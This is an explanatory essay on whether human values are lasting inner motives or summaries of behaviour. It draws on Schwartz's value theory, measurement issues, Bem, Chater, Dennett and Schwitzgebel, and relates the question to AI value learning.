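# Are human values stable inner sources of choice, or summaries of what people do in different situations?

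## What the question asks

In psychology and everyday speech, a value is something, such as honesty, security or independence, that a person treats as important across many situations. People cite values to explain what they do, and social scientists measure them with questionnaires to help explain opinions and behaviour. People disagree about whether a value is a lasting inner source of a person's choices or a convenient description of those choices.

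Anna is an invented person who answers "honesty" at once when friends ask what matters most to her. If a cashier hands her too much change, she gives it back, even when nobody would notice. But in the showroom where she sells kitchens, she praises clients' taste when she thinks it is dreadful. Does Anna value honesty? One possible answer is that she does, because something in her favours honesty, though the pressure of the job overrides it. Another is that "Anna values honesty" is a summary of how she tends to behave, fairly accurate for shops and less so for showrooms, and that nothing further inside her makes it true or false.

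### Two readings

Alexey Turchin, who writes on AI safety, presents these answers as rival readings of the phrase "human values". On the source view, values really exist. Each person has a single stable source, somewhere in the brain, that completely determines what they claim, do, feel and measurably prefer, and a good enough method could measure it without ambiguity. On the summary view, values are useful descriptions. Many influences shape people's choices at once, including the situation, learned behaviour, mood, unconscious desires and chance, and the word "values" is a simplified way to describe the resulting behaviour.

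A similar split appears in the AI safety literature. In *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger compared the theories of 22 authors and found that most were close to one of two poles: "internalist" theories, in which values are hidden in the brain, and "behaviorist" theories, in which values appear only in behaviour such as approval or choice. These poles match the source and summary views only loosely. Behaviorist theories generally merge values with the method of extracting them, so if the method records approval, Anna values whatever she approves of. The summary view doesn't tie values to any particular method.

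Measurement theory draws the contrast more sharply. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, ask the reader to imagine several mediocre thermometers, read at different times and places. Their readings rise and fall together because temperature causes all of them. An economic index, by contrast, sums up how companies are doing, and nobody thinks it makes them prosper. Psychologists call measures like the thermometer readings reflective and measures like the index formative. Gruijters and Fleuren (2017), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, give socioeconomic status as a clear formative case, since no process inside a person corresponds to it and researchers build it from facts such as income and education.

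On the source view, Anna's honesty is like temperature, which stays the same when one thermometer is removed. There is therefore a fact about whether her flattery in the showroom reflects how much she values honesty. On the summary view, her honesty is like socioeconomic status. Removing income from an index of status produces a different index, and whoever summarizes Anna's behavior similarly has to decide whether to include the flattery. This doesn't make her honesty a fiction, because an index can be accurate and useful for prediction.

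Two other views don't fit this division. One is that values are many learned parts of a person, each triggered by its own circumstances. The other is that a value is a commitment a person makes and can then keep or break.

### Four claims inside the source view

Turchin's wording of the source view is strong, and someone could accept a good deal of it without accepting the whole. It contains four claims that evidence can test one at a time:

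1. Values are single. One system lies behind a person's choices, not several unconnected ones.
2. Values last. The system is much the same years later.
3. Values carry over from one situation to another.
4. Values are causally prior. They are there before the choices and answers they explain, and they help to produce them.

Anna's values can be "single" in this sense even if she cares about many things. The psychologist Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, describes a person as having many values, ranked by importance in one system of priorities. His account also includes carry-over, because values transcend particular actions and situations, and causal priority, because their relative importance guides action. Honesty, one of his examples, is relevant at work and in school, in business and politics, and with family, friends or strangers. He is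 less definite about how long values last. He calls them "deeply rooted", but none of the six features he lists is about duration, and he counts trauma and emigration among the experiences that affect people's priorities. *From Affect to Values*, which starts from the same theory, describes values as guiding thought and behaviour across situations and over the years.

Any of the four claims can hold while another fails. Suppose Anna has returned excess change and flattered clients for twenty years. Her conduct in each setting has lasted, but her candour in one has not carried over to the other. She may even have two unconnected habits, one she owes to a strict mother and one to her first sales manager. In that case her values have lasted, but no single value lies behind both habits. Or suppose she was blunt with everybody at twenty-five and is tactful with everybody at fifty. Her priorities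 applied throughout her life at each age, but they changed between the two.

It is less obvious that causal priority is separate from the other properties. Anna might give the same answers to a questionnaire every year for a decade, and act in line with them wherever she goes, because she has kept the same job, friends and town. Each year she answers by recalling what she has been doing. Her answers would be steady and would match her conduct, but no value would have produced either. She might also read about a fraud over breakfast, resolve to be scrupulous, correct an invoice at noon and forget the matter by Friday. Her resolve would have caused the choice but not lasted. A study that finds people's answers steady over many years therefore supports the claim that values last, but doesn't show whether those values influenced what people did.

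Schwartz holds that values apply across situations but influence action only when the situation makes them relevant. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* reconciles these claims by separating value traits from value states. A value trait is how important a value is to a person in general, and a value state is how important it is to them at one moment, during one activity. Honesty may be high in Anna as a trait but low as a state while she is showing somebody a worktop. The distinction is reasonable, but it can be misused to explain away every lapse. A fair test of whether honesty carries over between situations therefore has to fix beforehand which situations call for it.

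### Value, preference, attitude, trait, reward

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. This definition leans towards the source view because it describes values as guiding people. The looser definition at the start of this section, what a person treats as important across many situations, leaves the dispute open. By that definition, honesty is one of Anna's values if she treats it as important in enough of her life, and the views differ over what in her makes this so.

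A preference ranks particular options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Anna prefers tea to coffee. She also prefers closing a sale to telling a client that his tiles are ugly. Her preference for tea probably involves no values, but her choice in the showroom sets honesty against her income and her wish not to hurt people. Schwartz thinks nearly all behaviour involves several values in this way, and he warns against inferring values from particular opinions. Someone who picks freedom of speech as the most important goal for the country may be tolerant and open-minded, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

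Research on AI often ignores the difference between values and preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values.

There has been a similar dispute about whether preferences are inner states. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, without reference to the mind, but economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Guala takes preferences to be dispositions, rather than mental states or patterns of behaviour. These dispositions depend on beliefs, and different inner mechanisms can underlie them. On this view, Anna's preference for tea is a readiness to choose it, given what she believes is in the pot, whatever brain processes produce that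 readiness.

An attitude is directed at a particular thing, as when Anna cannot stand self-service tills. Eagly and Chaiken (1993) define an attitude as an inner tendency to evaluate something with favour or disfavour, and they distinguish it from the remarks and grimaces that express it. Psychologists also disagree about what this tendency consists of. *The Role and Reprocessing of Attitudes in Fostering Employee Work Happiness* describes one camp that thinks people store attitudes in long-term memory and another that thinks they form attitudes on the spot from whatever information is accessible. In a third view, which combines the two, people build each evaluation from fairly stable stored material.

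Personality traits are harder to keep apart from values, because the same word often names both. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with kindness. A person who values kindness has it as an important motive, while a person with the trait tends to be kind. Anna may value honesty more than anyone else she knows and still be only average in the trait, because she is less honest in the showroom, where she spends much of her week. Lake and colleagues cite other researchers who regard values as surface manifestations of traits. They acknowledge some support for this view, since traits predict later values more strongly than values predict later traits.

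Reward, in the technical sense, is the signal that strengthens whatever behaviour or thought led to it, in an animal or a learning program. If a client signs a contract just after Anna compliments them, the signature acts as a reward, and she becomes slightly more likely to compliment clients again. This can happen even if she doesn't think flattery is important, or is ashamed of it. Writers on AI safety sometimes don't distinguish reward from values. Turchin and Denkenberger say that Stuart Armstrong, one of the most prolific authors in their survey, seems to use "human values" and "human reward function" interchangeably, and they doubt that the two are the same.

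### What a correlation measures

Much of the evidence about values is reported as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1 the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, at −1 one falls steadily as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%. If you pick two people at random and guess that whoever scores higher on one measure also scores higher on the other, you will be right about 60% of the time at a correlation of 0.3 and about 72% of the time at 0.63, assuming the scores follow the usual bell curve.

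Lake and colleagues report figures at both ends of that range, using a form of correlation computed around a chosen level of a score. For traditional values and related behaviour, the correlation was 0.63 around the 90th percentile of importance and 0.22 around the 10th. Behaviour followed the value much more closely among people who considered it important.

A correlation between people's scores at two times measures how well they keep their places relative to one another. Psychologists call this rank-order stability, and it can be high even when everyone changes. If everybody in a town became less honest by the same amount over ten years, the correlation between their old and new honesty scores would be a perfect 1.

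Correlations between behaviors also don't show what causes them. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and a common explanation is that a single general ability affects all the scores. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a different model, in which separate abilities help one another grow and there is no common cause. In its simplest form, where every ability helps every other equally, this model implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a model with one general factor. Similarly, if people who return excess change also tend to file honest tax returns, either a shared inner source or separate habits that reinforce each other could explain it. Distinguishing these explanations takes other evidence, such as experiments that change one behavior and measure the effect on the others.

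### Why it matters for value learning

Value learning means getting an AI system to infer what people value from what they do, say or choose. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, works back from observed behaviour to the reward behind it. If Anna has a lasting inner source of choices, her returned change, her flattery and her survey answers are all traces of it, some of them distorted, and more traces ought to bring the system closer to it. If "Anna values honesty" only sums up what she does in the situations where somebody has watched her, more watching gives a fuller account of those situations, and the system has to guess about the rest. A common way of training language models produces a reward function, a rule for scoring answers, whether or not anything in people corresponds to it. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a program turns their comparisons into the reward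 function, and training adjusts the model to score well. Armstrong, whom Turchin and Denkenberger quote, complains that many proposals assume a true underlying reward and go straight to a procedure for finding it, though "it's very hard to make something converge better onto something you haven't defined". Smart and colleagues judged that 79% of the 94 papers they reviewed neither defined nor described what they meant by values. That count depends on the reviewers' reading, and they agreed with one another on this question about three times in four.

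## The view that values are lasting motives inside a person

The fullest version of the source view comes from social psychology. In the 1970s, Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one state of life, is preferable to its opposite. He thought each person holds a fairly small number of these beliefs, ranked by priority, and that they underlie many more attitudes. He hoped the concept could "unify the apparently diverse interests of all the sciences concerned with human behavior". Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* uses that sentence as its epigraph, and most research on values now uses Schwartz's theory.

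In Rokeach's questionnaire, people separately ranked two lists of 18 values, one of goals in life and one of ways of behaving, such as being honest. According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, critics objected that some of the goals, such as happiness and inner harmony, were emotional states rather than aims that guide a life. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* summarizes Rokeach's view that values are likely to change only when people notice a conflict between their values and their idea of themselves. On this account, Anna could flatter clients for years and value honesty as much as ever, provided she never came to see herself as a liar.

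### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz started from Rokeach's list but wanted to explain why people hold these values and not others. He traces them to three problems that every human group faces: individuals have bodily needs, people have to coordinate with one another, and groups have to survive. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, calls values "cognitive representations of the motives" that people need to cope with these problems. On this view, people have the motive first, and the value is how they think and talk about it. For instance, Schwartz derives conformity from the fact that groups work badly if their members act on every impulse, and self-direction partly from a need for mastery.

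This exercise gave him ten values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) later divided them more finely in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. The table follows the order of the circle, so the values in the first and last rows are neighbours.

| Value | What the person wants | Finer division |
|---|---|---|
| Power | status, control over people and resources | over people; over resources |
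| Achievement | success by society's standards | none |
| Hedonism | pleasure | none |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | none |
| Self-direction | independence | in thought; in action |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | equality and justice; nature; tolerance |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to them | caring; dependability |
| Tradition | to keep up customs and religion | none |
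| Conformity | to avoid upsetting people or breaking rules | towards people; towards rules |
| Security | safety and stability | personal; in society |

The finer division makes 17 of the 19 values in the 2012 version. The other two are humility and face, which means protecting one's public image. Schwartz and colleagues include honesty in benevolence, along with being helpful and forgiving, rather than listing it separately.

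The circle is based on what happens when a person pursues two values in one action. Defying an authority expresses self-direction and is also somewhat exciting, so self-direction and stimulation are neighbours. It goes against conformity, which is therefore on the other side. Two broad oppositions result. Power and achievement, which serve a person's own interests, are opposite benevolence and universalism, which serve other people's. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour change, are opposite tradition, conformity and security, which resist it. Hedonism shares something with both achievement and stimulation.

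Schwartz has compared the circle to the range of colours, in which each shade runs into the next. He wrote in 1992 that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". If the theory is right, Anna has a lasting range of motives that blend in the same way, and researchers decide how many names to give them. A researcher looking for the inner cause of her caution therefore shouldn't expect to find a separate motive called security.

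Schwartz describes a money-sharing game, played by 90 people in Israel, that shows how a trade-off between values works. Each player divided money with an unidentified member of their group. The cooperative option was to keep the equivalent of €1 and give €0.80, which left the player with €0.20 less than they could have kept. The other two options maximized either the player's own takings or their lead over the other person. Benevolence favours the cooperative option and power favours the others. Among players in the upper half on benevolence and the lower half on power, 87% cooperated. Only 35% to 43% did in each of the other groups, including players who scored high on both values, so caring about other people was not enough if a player also cared a lot about power.

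The correlation with cooperation was highest for benevolence (0.38) and fell with each step around the circle in either direction. One way, it fell through universalism (0.32), self-direction (0.06), stimulation (−0.08), hedonism (−0.18) and achievement (−0.19) to power (−0.37). The other way, it fell through tradition (0.12), conformity (0.01) and security (−0.08) to power again. We wouldn't expect ten unrelated tastes to produce that order, which is a good argument for treating a person's values as one system. But ninety players is a small sample, and Schwartz acknowledges that correlations like these can't show that values caused the choices. For the causal claim, he relies on experiments in which bringing a value to mind changed what people did.

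He also describes how values might influence choices by affecting how a person sees the options. Important values come to mind easily and direct attention, so when two women consider the same job, one notices the independence it offers and the other notices what it would do to her social life. Each then feels drawn to the job or put off by it, often before she has consciously weighed it up.

### How researchers measure values

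People taking the Schwartz Value Survey read lists of items such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", pick out the most and least important, and then rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). This method assumes that people consciously hold abstract values and can report them accurately.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. One portrait of conformity reads, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Someone who has never thought about her values in the abstract may still recognize herself in this, and children as young as 11 can answer. But the older portraits often add a second sentence to the one about what is important to the person. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi point out in *Personality Traits and Personal Values* that this second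 sentence sometimes describes behavior. For example, one portrait of security adds that "she avoids anything that might endanger her safety". A person who agrees with this is partly reporting what she does, so her score partly measures the cautious behavior that the value is supposed to explain. The newest version of the questionnaire keeps only the sentence about importance.

In best-worst surveys, a third approach, people see small sets of values and pick the most and least important in each. Even someone who would rate every value as very important has to choose. A value's score is the number of times a person picks it as most important minus the number of times they pick it as least important.

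People don't have to choose between values on a rating scale, and most people rate most values as important. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found in five samples that between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten raw scores were positive. Researchers therefore usually subtract each person's average rating from each of their scores, which they call centring. Suppose Anna rates security at 5 and averages 5.2 over all items, while her brother rates security at 4 and averages 3. Her centred score is −0.2 and his is 1, so he gives security more priority even though she rated it higher. Schwartz thinks priority is what matters, because people choose between conflicting values, as the players in the money-sharing game did.

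Centring also has drawbacks. If a person's ten centred scores always add up to zero, a high score on one value forces others down. Because the sum never varies, the ten variances and the 90 covariances between different values must add up to zero. If all the scores vary equally, the average correlation must be −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever the people are like. Some of the conflict between values in centred data therefore comes from the arithmetic. Borg and Bardi also recovered the order of the circle from raw scores, though less neatly, so centring does not create that order. They add that centring may remove real information about a person, since someone who rates every value low may not live by values very much.

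### What the circle shows about one person

Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, count over 500 samples from almost 100 countries that support Schwartz's model. The usual test plots the values as points on a map, placing two values close together if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and the points form a rough ring. In 18 countries, local researchers also added values that they thought the list had missed, and the analysis showed no eleventh basic value. The ring shows only which values go together, so people in these countries can still differ a great deal over which ones they put first.

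The ten values are less distinct in survey data than in the diagram. Among the samples Schwartz examined in his 2021 essay, all ten were distinct in 30% of those that used his original survey and 80% of those that used the newest questionnaire. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz describe early tests of a short European version in which the estimated correlations between neighbouring values were close to 1 or above it. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but an estimate that corrects for measurement error can. Estimates this high mean that the answers don't distinguish between the two values.

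A single value can also combine motives that are only weakly related. In the 20-question survey that Gvirtz and colleagues analysed, with 80,814 respondents, the score for security combined one question about being organized with one about stable government. Its reliability was only 0.29, which for two questions implies a correlation of about 0.17. Evidently, many people wanted one without much wanting the other.

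A bigger limitation is that the map describes differences between people. Faster typists usually make fewer mistakes than slower ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but any one typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Similarly, people who care more than others about tradition also tend to care more about conformity, but that could be true even if the two values were unrelated within any single person.

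Some studies examine whether the circle also describes individuals. A technique called unfolding places people on the same map as the values, each person nearest to the values they rate highest. The map fits well only if people's own rankings follow the circle, so that someone who puts security first also ranks conformity high and self-direction low. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* reports a map of this kind for 1,523 Swiss and 1,149 British respondents, and the ten values formed the expected ring. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, asked smaller groups to report, during three separate weeks, how important each value was in what they were doing. They compared the pattern between people with the pattern within each person, both for these value states and for general priorities. All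 four patterns matched the circle to some degree but departed from it in places.

The circle therefore doesn't come only from comparing people with one another, but it may not come from a lasting source inside them either. Schwartz and colleagues trace it to conflicts that people experience in everyday decisions, and many of those conflicts exist outside the person. Nobody can both obey an order and defy it, or give money away and keep it. Even a person with no lasting priorities would find these actions hard to combine. If roughly the same actions are hard to combine in every society, summaries of what people do would also form much the same circle everywhere. The circle's recurrence across countries is strong evidence that values have a common structure, but that structure is also consistent with the summary view.

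### Values and personality traits

Psychologists who study both traits and values tend to apply the summary view to traits but not to values. Parks-Leduc and colleagues describe traits as "summaries of an individual's responses and behaviors". Values, by contrast, are motives, and a person may not act on them.

Scores on values and personality traits overlap only partly, which suggests that values are not just another name for traits. Parks-Leduc and colleagues pooled 60 studies that measured Schwartz's ten values alongside the five broad traits used in most personality research: openness to experience, agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Only two of the 50 correlations were above 0.5, those between agreeableness and benevolence (0.61) and between openness and self-direction (0.52). Emotional stability had no significant relation to any value. These figures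 are corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires; without the correction, the strongest correlation was 0.45. Even at 0.61, agreeableness accounts for only 37% of the variation in benevolence. The true overlap may be smaller still, because measuring values with portraits that describe conduct tended to produce higher correlations with traits.

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who developed one of the main trait questionnaires, think traits are more fundamental than values. In their model, traits are basic tendencies with a biological origin, and values are among the "characteristic adaptations" that form as those tendencies interact with culture and events. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, still classifies Schwartz's values this way. Parks-Leduc and colleagues describe the model as milder than the claim that values are only surface expressions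 of traits, because it holds that traits influence values without determining them. For example, a person with no creative talent can learn to value creativity from her parents.

The pooled correlations don't refute this model, because it never predicted strong ones. They also can't show whether traits or values came first, and each may influence the other. Someone who values benevolence may look after her younger siblings every day until caring for people becomes a settled pattern, which psychologists would then call a trait. If McCrae and Costa are right, the source view is right that something lasting inside Anna shapes her choices. But it would be more like temperament than like honesty, and her values would have developed from it through her upbringing and experience.

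### Fixed tastes and changing prices

Schwartz thinks that circumstances reshape values. People whose jobs give them freedom come to rate self-direction higher, and people who live through economic hardship come to rate security and power higher. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker saw tastes as much more stable. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people, and that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, income or accumulated experience. On their account, a worker who moves to a freer job has the same tastes as before, but independence is now easier for her to get.

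The theory relies on a distinction between what people buy and what they ultimately want. People want things like health or the enjoyment of music, and they produce these for themselves out of purchases, time and skill. In a simplified form of Stigler and Becker's example, a listener's enjoyment of music M depends on the hours she listens, t, and on the skill S that she has built up by listening in the past:

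M = f(t, S)

As S grows, she gets more enjoyment from each hour of listening, so a given amount of enjoyment takes fewer hours. If she responds strongly enough to this change, she will listen more than she used to. Stigler and Becker would say that her taste is the same and that, because of her past listening, she now needs less time to satisfy it, whereas a friend might say that she has developed a taste for music.

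If Anna was blunt at twenty-five and tactful at fifty, they could explain the change in the same way. They could say that she always wanted the same mixture of income, company and self-respect, but bluntness began to cost her money when she started working on commission, and tact became easier with practice.

It is hard to see what could refute the general claim, because whenever two people in the same circumstances choose differently, or one person changes while prices and income stay the same, a defender can suppose that some unmeasured skill or cost differed. Stigler and Becker accepted that their thesis had no direct proof and defended it by how much it could explain. They also fairly objected that an economist who is free to say "her tastes changed" can explain anything too.

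However, particular versions of the claim can fail. Suppose an economist says that Anna is tactful because she earns commission, and predicts that she will become blunter on a fixed salary. If she moves to a fixed salary and stays just as tactful, that explanation was wrong. The economist may reply that tact takes her no effort after twenty-five years. That reply can also be tested, because it implies that less practised colleagues should become blunter after the same move. The belief that a fixed taste lies behind all this behaviour is compatible with any result, so it adds nothing to what the particular explanations predict.

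## The view that values are summaries of what people do

If a fixed taste adds nothing to our explanations of Anna's tact, a simpler theory can leave it out. The summary view applies this reasoning to values in general. Its weaker form allows that many lasting things inside Anna affect what she does, such as her habits, her temperament and her memory of being caught lying at school. "Honesty" describes the behavior these together produce in the situations she meets, rather than any of the causes themselves, and the description can be true or false. The stronger form holds that Anna responds to each moment as it comes, and that anyone who calls her honest, including Anna herself, is making up a story rather than describing her.

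Turchin's own position is somewhere between the two. He doesn't think people can choose their descriptions at will. What people say they prefer is a fact, at least while they are saying it, but he doubts that a deeper level of "true values" generates what they say.

### Turchin's arguments

Turchin first argues that descriptions of values depend on the observer. If an engineer writes a goal into a program, the goal is there whether or not anyone is watching, and a good enough method could find it. But some processes behave only a little like goal-seekers, and how we describe them depends on how detailed a model we want. Turchin compares them to a mountain with several summits, which you can count as one mountain, two or three, depending on the level of detail. A friend might credit Anna with one value, honesty, while a colleague credits her with two, honesty towards strangers and politeness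 towards clients. Neither is wrong, but they may expect her to act differently in a new situation.

This argument is stronger evidence that the number of values is partly up to us than that values don't exist. Once a surveyor has decided how deep a dip must be to separate two summits, the number of summits depends only on the terrain. Turchin's standard for existence is also very demanding. He says values would exist only if we could pinpoint a region of the brain that holds them as explicit rules, and he points out that no single neuron codes for a preference. But Anna's command of French is a lasting inner state that helps produce what she says in Paris, even though it depends on many parts of her brain and she may be unable to state most of its rules.

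Turchin's second argument is that declared values predict behaviour poorly. People asked for their ultimate goals improvise a respectable list, such as family and friendship, and then act under the influence of hurry, drink, tiredness or other people. He relies heavily on experiments in which a small change in the situation altered what many people did. He also describes someone who badly wants a cake but wants just as much to stick to a diet. This person does nothing, so an observer sees no sign of either motive.

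The cake example supports the source view more than Turchin seems to notice, because it works only if both motives exist and conflict. It is a good reason not to infer values directly from behaviour, and it counts against a single source, but not against inner causes. The poor record of declared values also doesn't show that people lack lasting values, since they may have them and describe them badly.

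The third argument is that people don't "have" values in the way they have music files, which they can delete or give to a friend, because a value can't be separated from the rest of the mind. If a man says he likes poetry, we don't know whether he writes it every day or reads it twice a week, or whether he reads Homer, Byron or his girlfriend's poems. To answer, we would have to describe his memories, his skills and his relationship, and Turchin thinks a complete account would reproduce his whole brain. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to copy a person's values into a machine without the rest of the mind. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the man likes poetry, which can be true even though it leaves out most of his reading habits.

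Turchin suggests that momentary wants might be a better starting point than values. He can tell from the tone of his cat's meows whether she wants food, an open door or a cuddle, whereas working out her values would take a lot of assumptions. Wants are probably easier to detect, but people talk about values largely because they need to know what someone will want next year or in a new situation, and they can't learn that from a list of current wants.

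### Learning about oneself from outside

Anna doesn't experience her honesty as a statistic about her behaviour, so anyone who holds the summary view has to explain why values feel like inner causes. The psychologist Daryl Bem offered part of an explanation in the 1960s with self-perception theory, which proposed that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they do and in what circumstances. When their inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they are in much the same position as somebody watching them. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may reply that he supposes he does, because he is always eating it.

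Bem used this idea to reinterpret an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Students did an hour of dull tasks, and the experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct clashes with their beliefs. He argued that a dollar was too little to justify a lie, so the students reduced the discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. Bem thought the result could be explained without discomfort. Someone who praises a task for $20 may only want the money, but someone who praises it for $1 probably means it, and he thought the students drew that conclusion about themselves. When Bem described the experiment to outsiders, they guessed the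 same pattern of ratings.

In this way, Anna could have inferred that she is honest from years of returning excess change without reward. Her compliments in the showroom don't weaken this belief, because her commission explains them.

More recent evidence fits neither explanation well. In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, published in 2024, researchers had students write essays against their own opinions. The topic was a rise in tuition fees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Students who had a choice about writing ended up with much the same attitudes as students who were told to write. Bem should have expected a difference, because people can learn little about their own opinions from an essay they were told to write. The researchers did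 find a difference in attitude between students who wrote against their own opinions and students who wrote a neutral essay. Perhaps people treat what they have written as evidence of what they think, even when they were told to write it. But arguing for higher fees also means thinking of reasons for them, and some students may have persuaded themselves.

Even if Bem is right, people may be inferring an inner state that already exists. A woman can learn from a thermometer that she has a fever, but she had the fever before she looked. To rule out a lasting inner value, the summary view needs a further claim, which the behavioural scientist Nick Chater makes in *The Mind is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no store of beliefs, motives and values below the level of consciousness, and that when someone asks what they want, their brains improvise an answer so quickly that they seem to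 be looking it up.

Chater draws an analogy with vision. The eye picks up fine detail only near the centre of gaze, yet we seem to see a whole room sharply and in full colour. Whenever we wonder about a corner of the room, we glance at it and find the detail there, so we assume we could see it all along. In the same way, when Anna wonders what matters to her, "honesty" comes to mind at once, and she assumes the answer was already there. Chater's evidence includes experiments in which people readily explained choices they had not made.

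However, Chater does think that something lasts from one choice to the next. On his account, the brain keeps traces of earlier thoughts and actions and uses them as precedents, much as judges decide a new case by looking at old ones. When a cashier gives Anna too much change, she does what fits with what she has done before. So her past influences her choices from inside, even if no principle of honesty does. This brings Chater closer to the weaker form of the summary view than his title suggests. A court that follows its own precedents can be reliably lenient towards first offenders even if nobody has written down a policy of leniency, and a lawyer would be right to call it lenient.

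### When a summary is true

A summary can be objectively right, like the lawyer's remark about the court, and this is the main objection to the stronger form of the view. The philosopher Dennett (1991) makes this point about beliefs in *Real Patterns*, where he compares them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but it is very useful for predicting what the object will do. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but doesn't help predict anything.

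Dennett illustrates his test with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Each picture has ten rows, and in every row groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, forming five black bars down the picture. Random noise then changes some of the dots. You could send someone the picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), or send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Dennett considers a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

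Information theory gives the size of the saving. If a share p of the dots break the rule at random, correcting them takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Stating the rule takes a few more bits. Correcting the dots takes about 73 bits when 1% of them are wrong and about 730 when 25% are wrong. At 50% it takes the full 900, so the rule saves no bits and the pattern is gone.

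We can apply this test to Anna with invented figures. Suppose we have a record of 1,000 occasions on which she could have been honest or dishonest. She was honest on 95% of the 600 occasions outside work and 30% of the 400 in the showroom. The rule "Anna is honest" is right on 690 occasions, and correcting it takes about 893 bits instead of the 1,000 needed without a rule. The rule "Anna is honest except with clients" is right on 850 occasions, and correcting it takes about 524 bits, provided we know where she was each time. By Dennett's standard, both rules describe real patterns as long as they also help us predict what she does next.

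Dennett imagines two gamblers in a similar position. Jones bets on a simple pattern and budgets for many errors, while Brown bets on a complicated one and makes fewer. Brown thinks his pattern is more real, but Jones points out that he is getting just as rich with much less work. Similarly, the short rule is enough for a neighbour deciding whether to leave Anna his keys, but a client who wants an opinion on his tiles needs the longer one.

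This answers much of Turchin's argument about the mountain. Which description we use depends on what we need it for, but whether that description shortens the record and predicts new cases depends on Anna. Turchin himself supposes that a set of inferred preferences might predict about 80% of a person's choices, which is plenty for a manufacturer deciding how many red T-shirts to make. Preferences that predicted choices this well would pass Dennett's test.

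Turchin worries more about rare and terrible choices, such as the one in *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother in a Nazi camp has to decide which of her children will die. Dennett partly supports him, because on his account two good summaries of a person can agree about her everyday behaviour but disagree about a choice this serious. He describes two people who interpret a woman called Ella differently and predict her behaviour equally well over the long run, but only one expects her to kill herself. If she does, the other can count it as one of the errors they both expected to make. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. He still allows that some interpretations are plainly wrong, because their defenders need ever more far-fetched excuses.

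### Acting, feeling and thinking

A record of conduct also leaves out much of what we mean by valuing something. Suppose Anna's colleague Piotr returns excess change and flatters clients as often as she does. He returns the change because he is afraid of being caught on camera, and he feels no guilt about the flattery, whereas Anna is ashamed of hers. Most people would say that Anna values honesty more, even though their records are identical.

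The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's broader, dispositional account of attitudes can distinguish Anna from Piotr. On his view, having an attitude means being disposed to act, feel and think in ways that fit a certain profile closely enough. For honesty, the profile might include returning money when nobody is looking, feeling uncomfortable about misleading people, and noticing that a sentence in a brochure is accurate but deceptive. Nobody has to fit all of it, and some departures have good excuses. Anna fits much of this profile, while Piotr fits mainly the part a shopkeeper can see.

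In Schwitzgebel's best-known example, a professor sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet she is regularly surprised when a Black student says something clever. Schwitzgebel thinks she fits part of the profile of someone who believes the claim. Once we have said which part, he thinks, there is no further fact, such as a hidden sentence in her head, that settles what she really believes. If he is right, "Does Anna value honesty?" may not have a yes-or-no answer, but we can still describe her accurately. Dennett takes a similar view of beliefs, treating statements about what someone believes as indirect measurements of dispositions spread through the brain and body.

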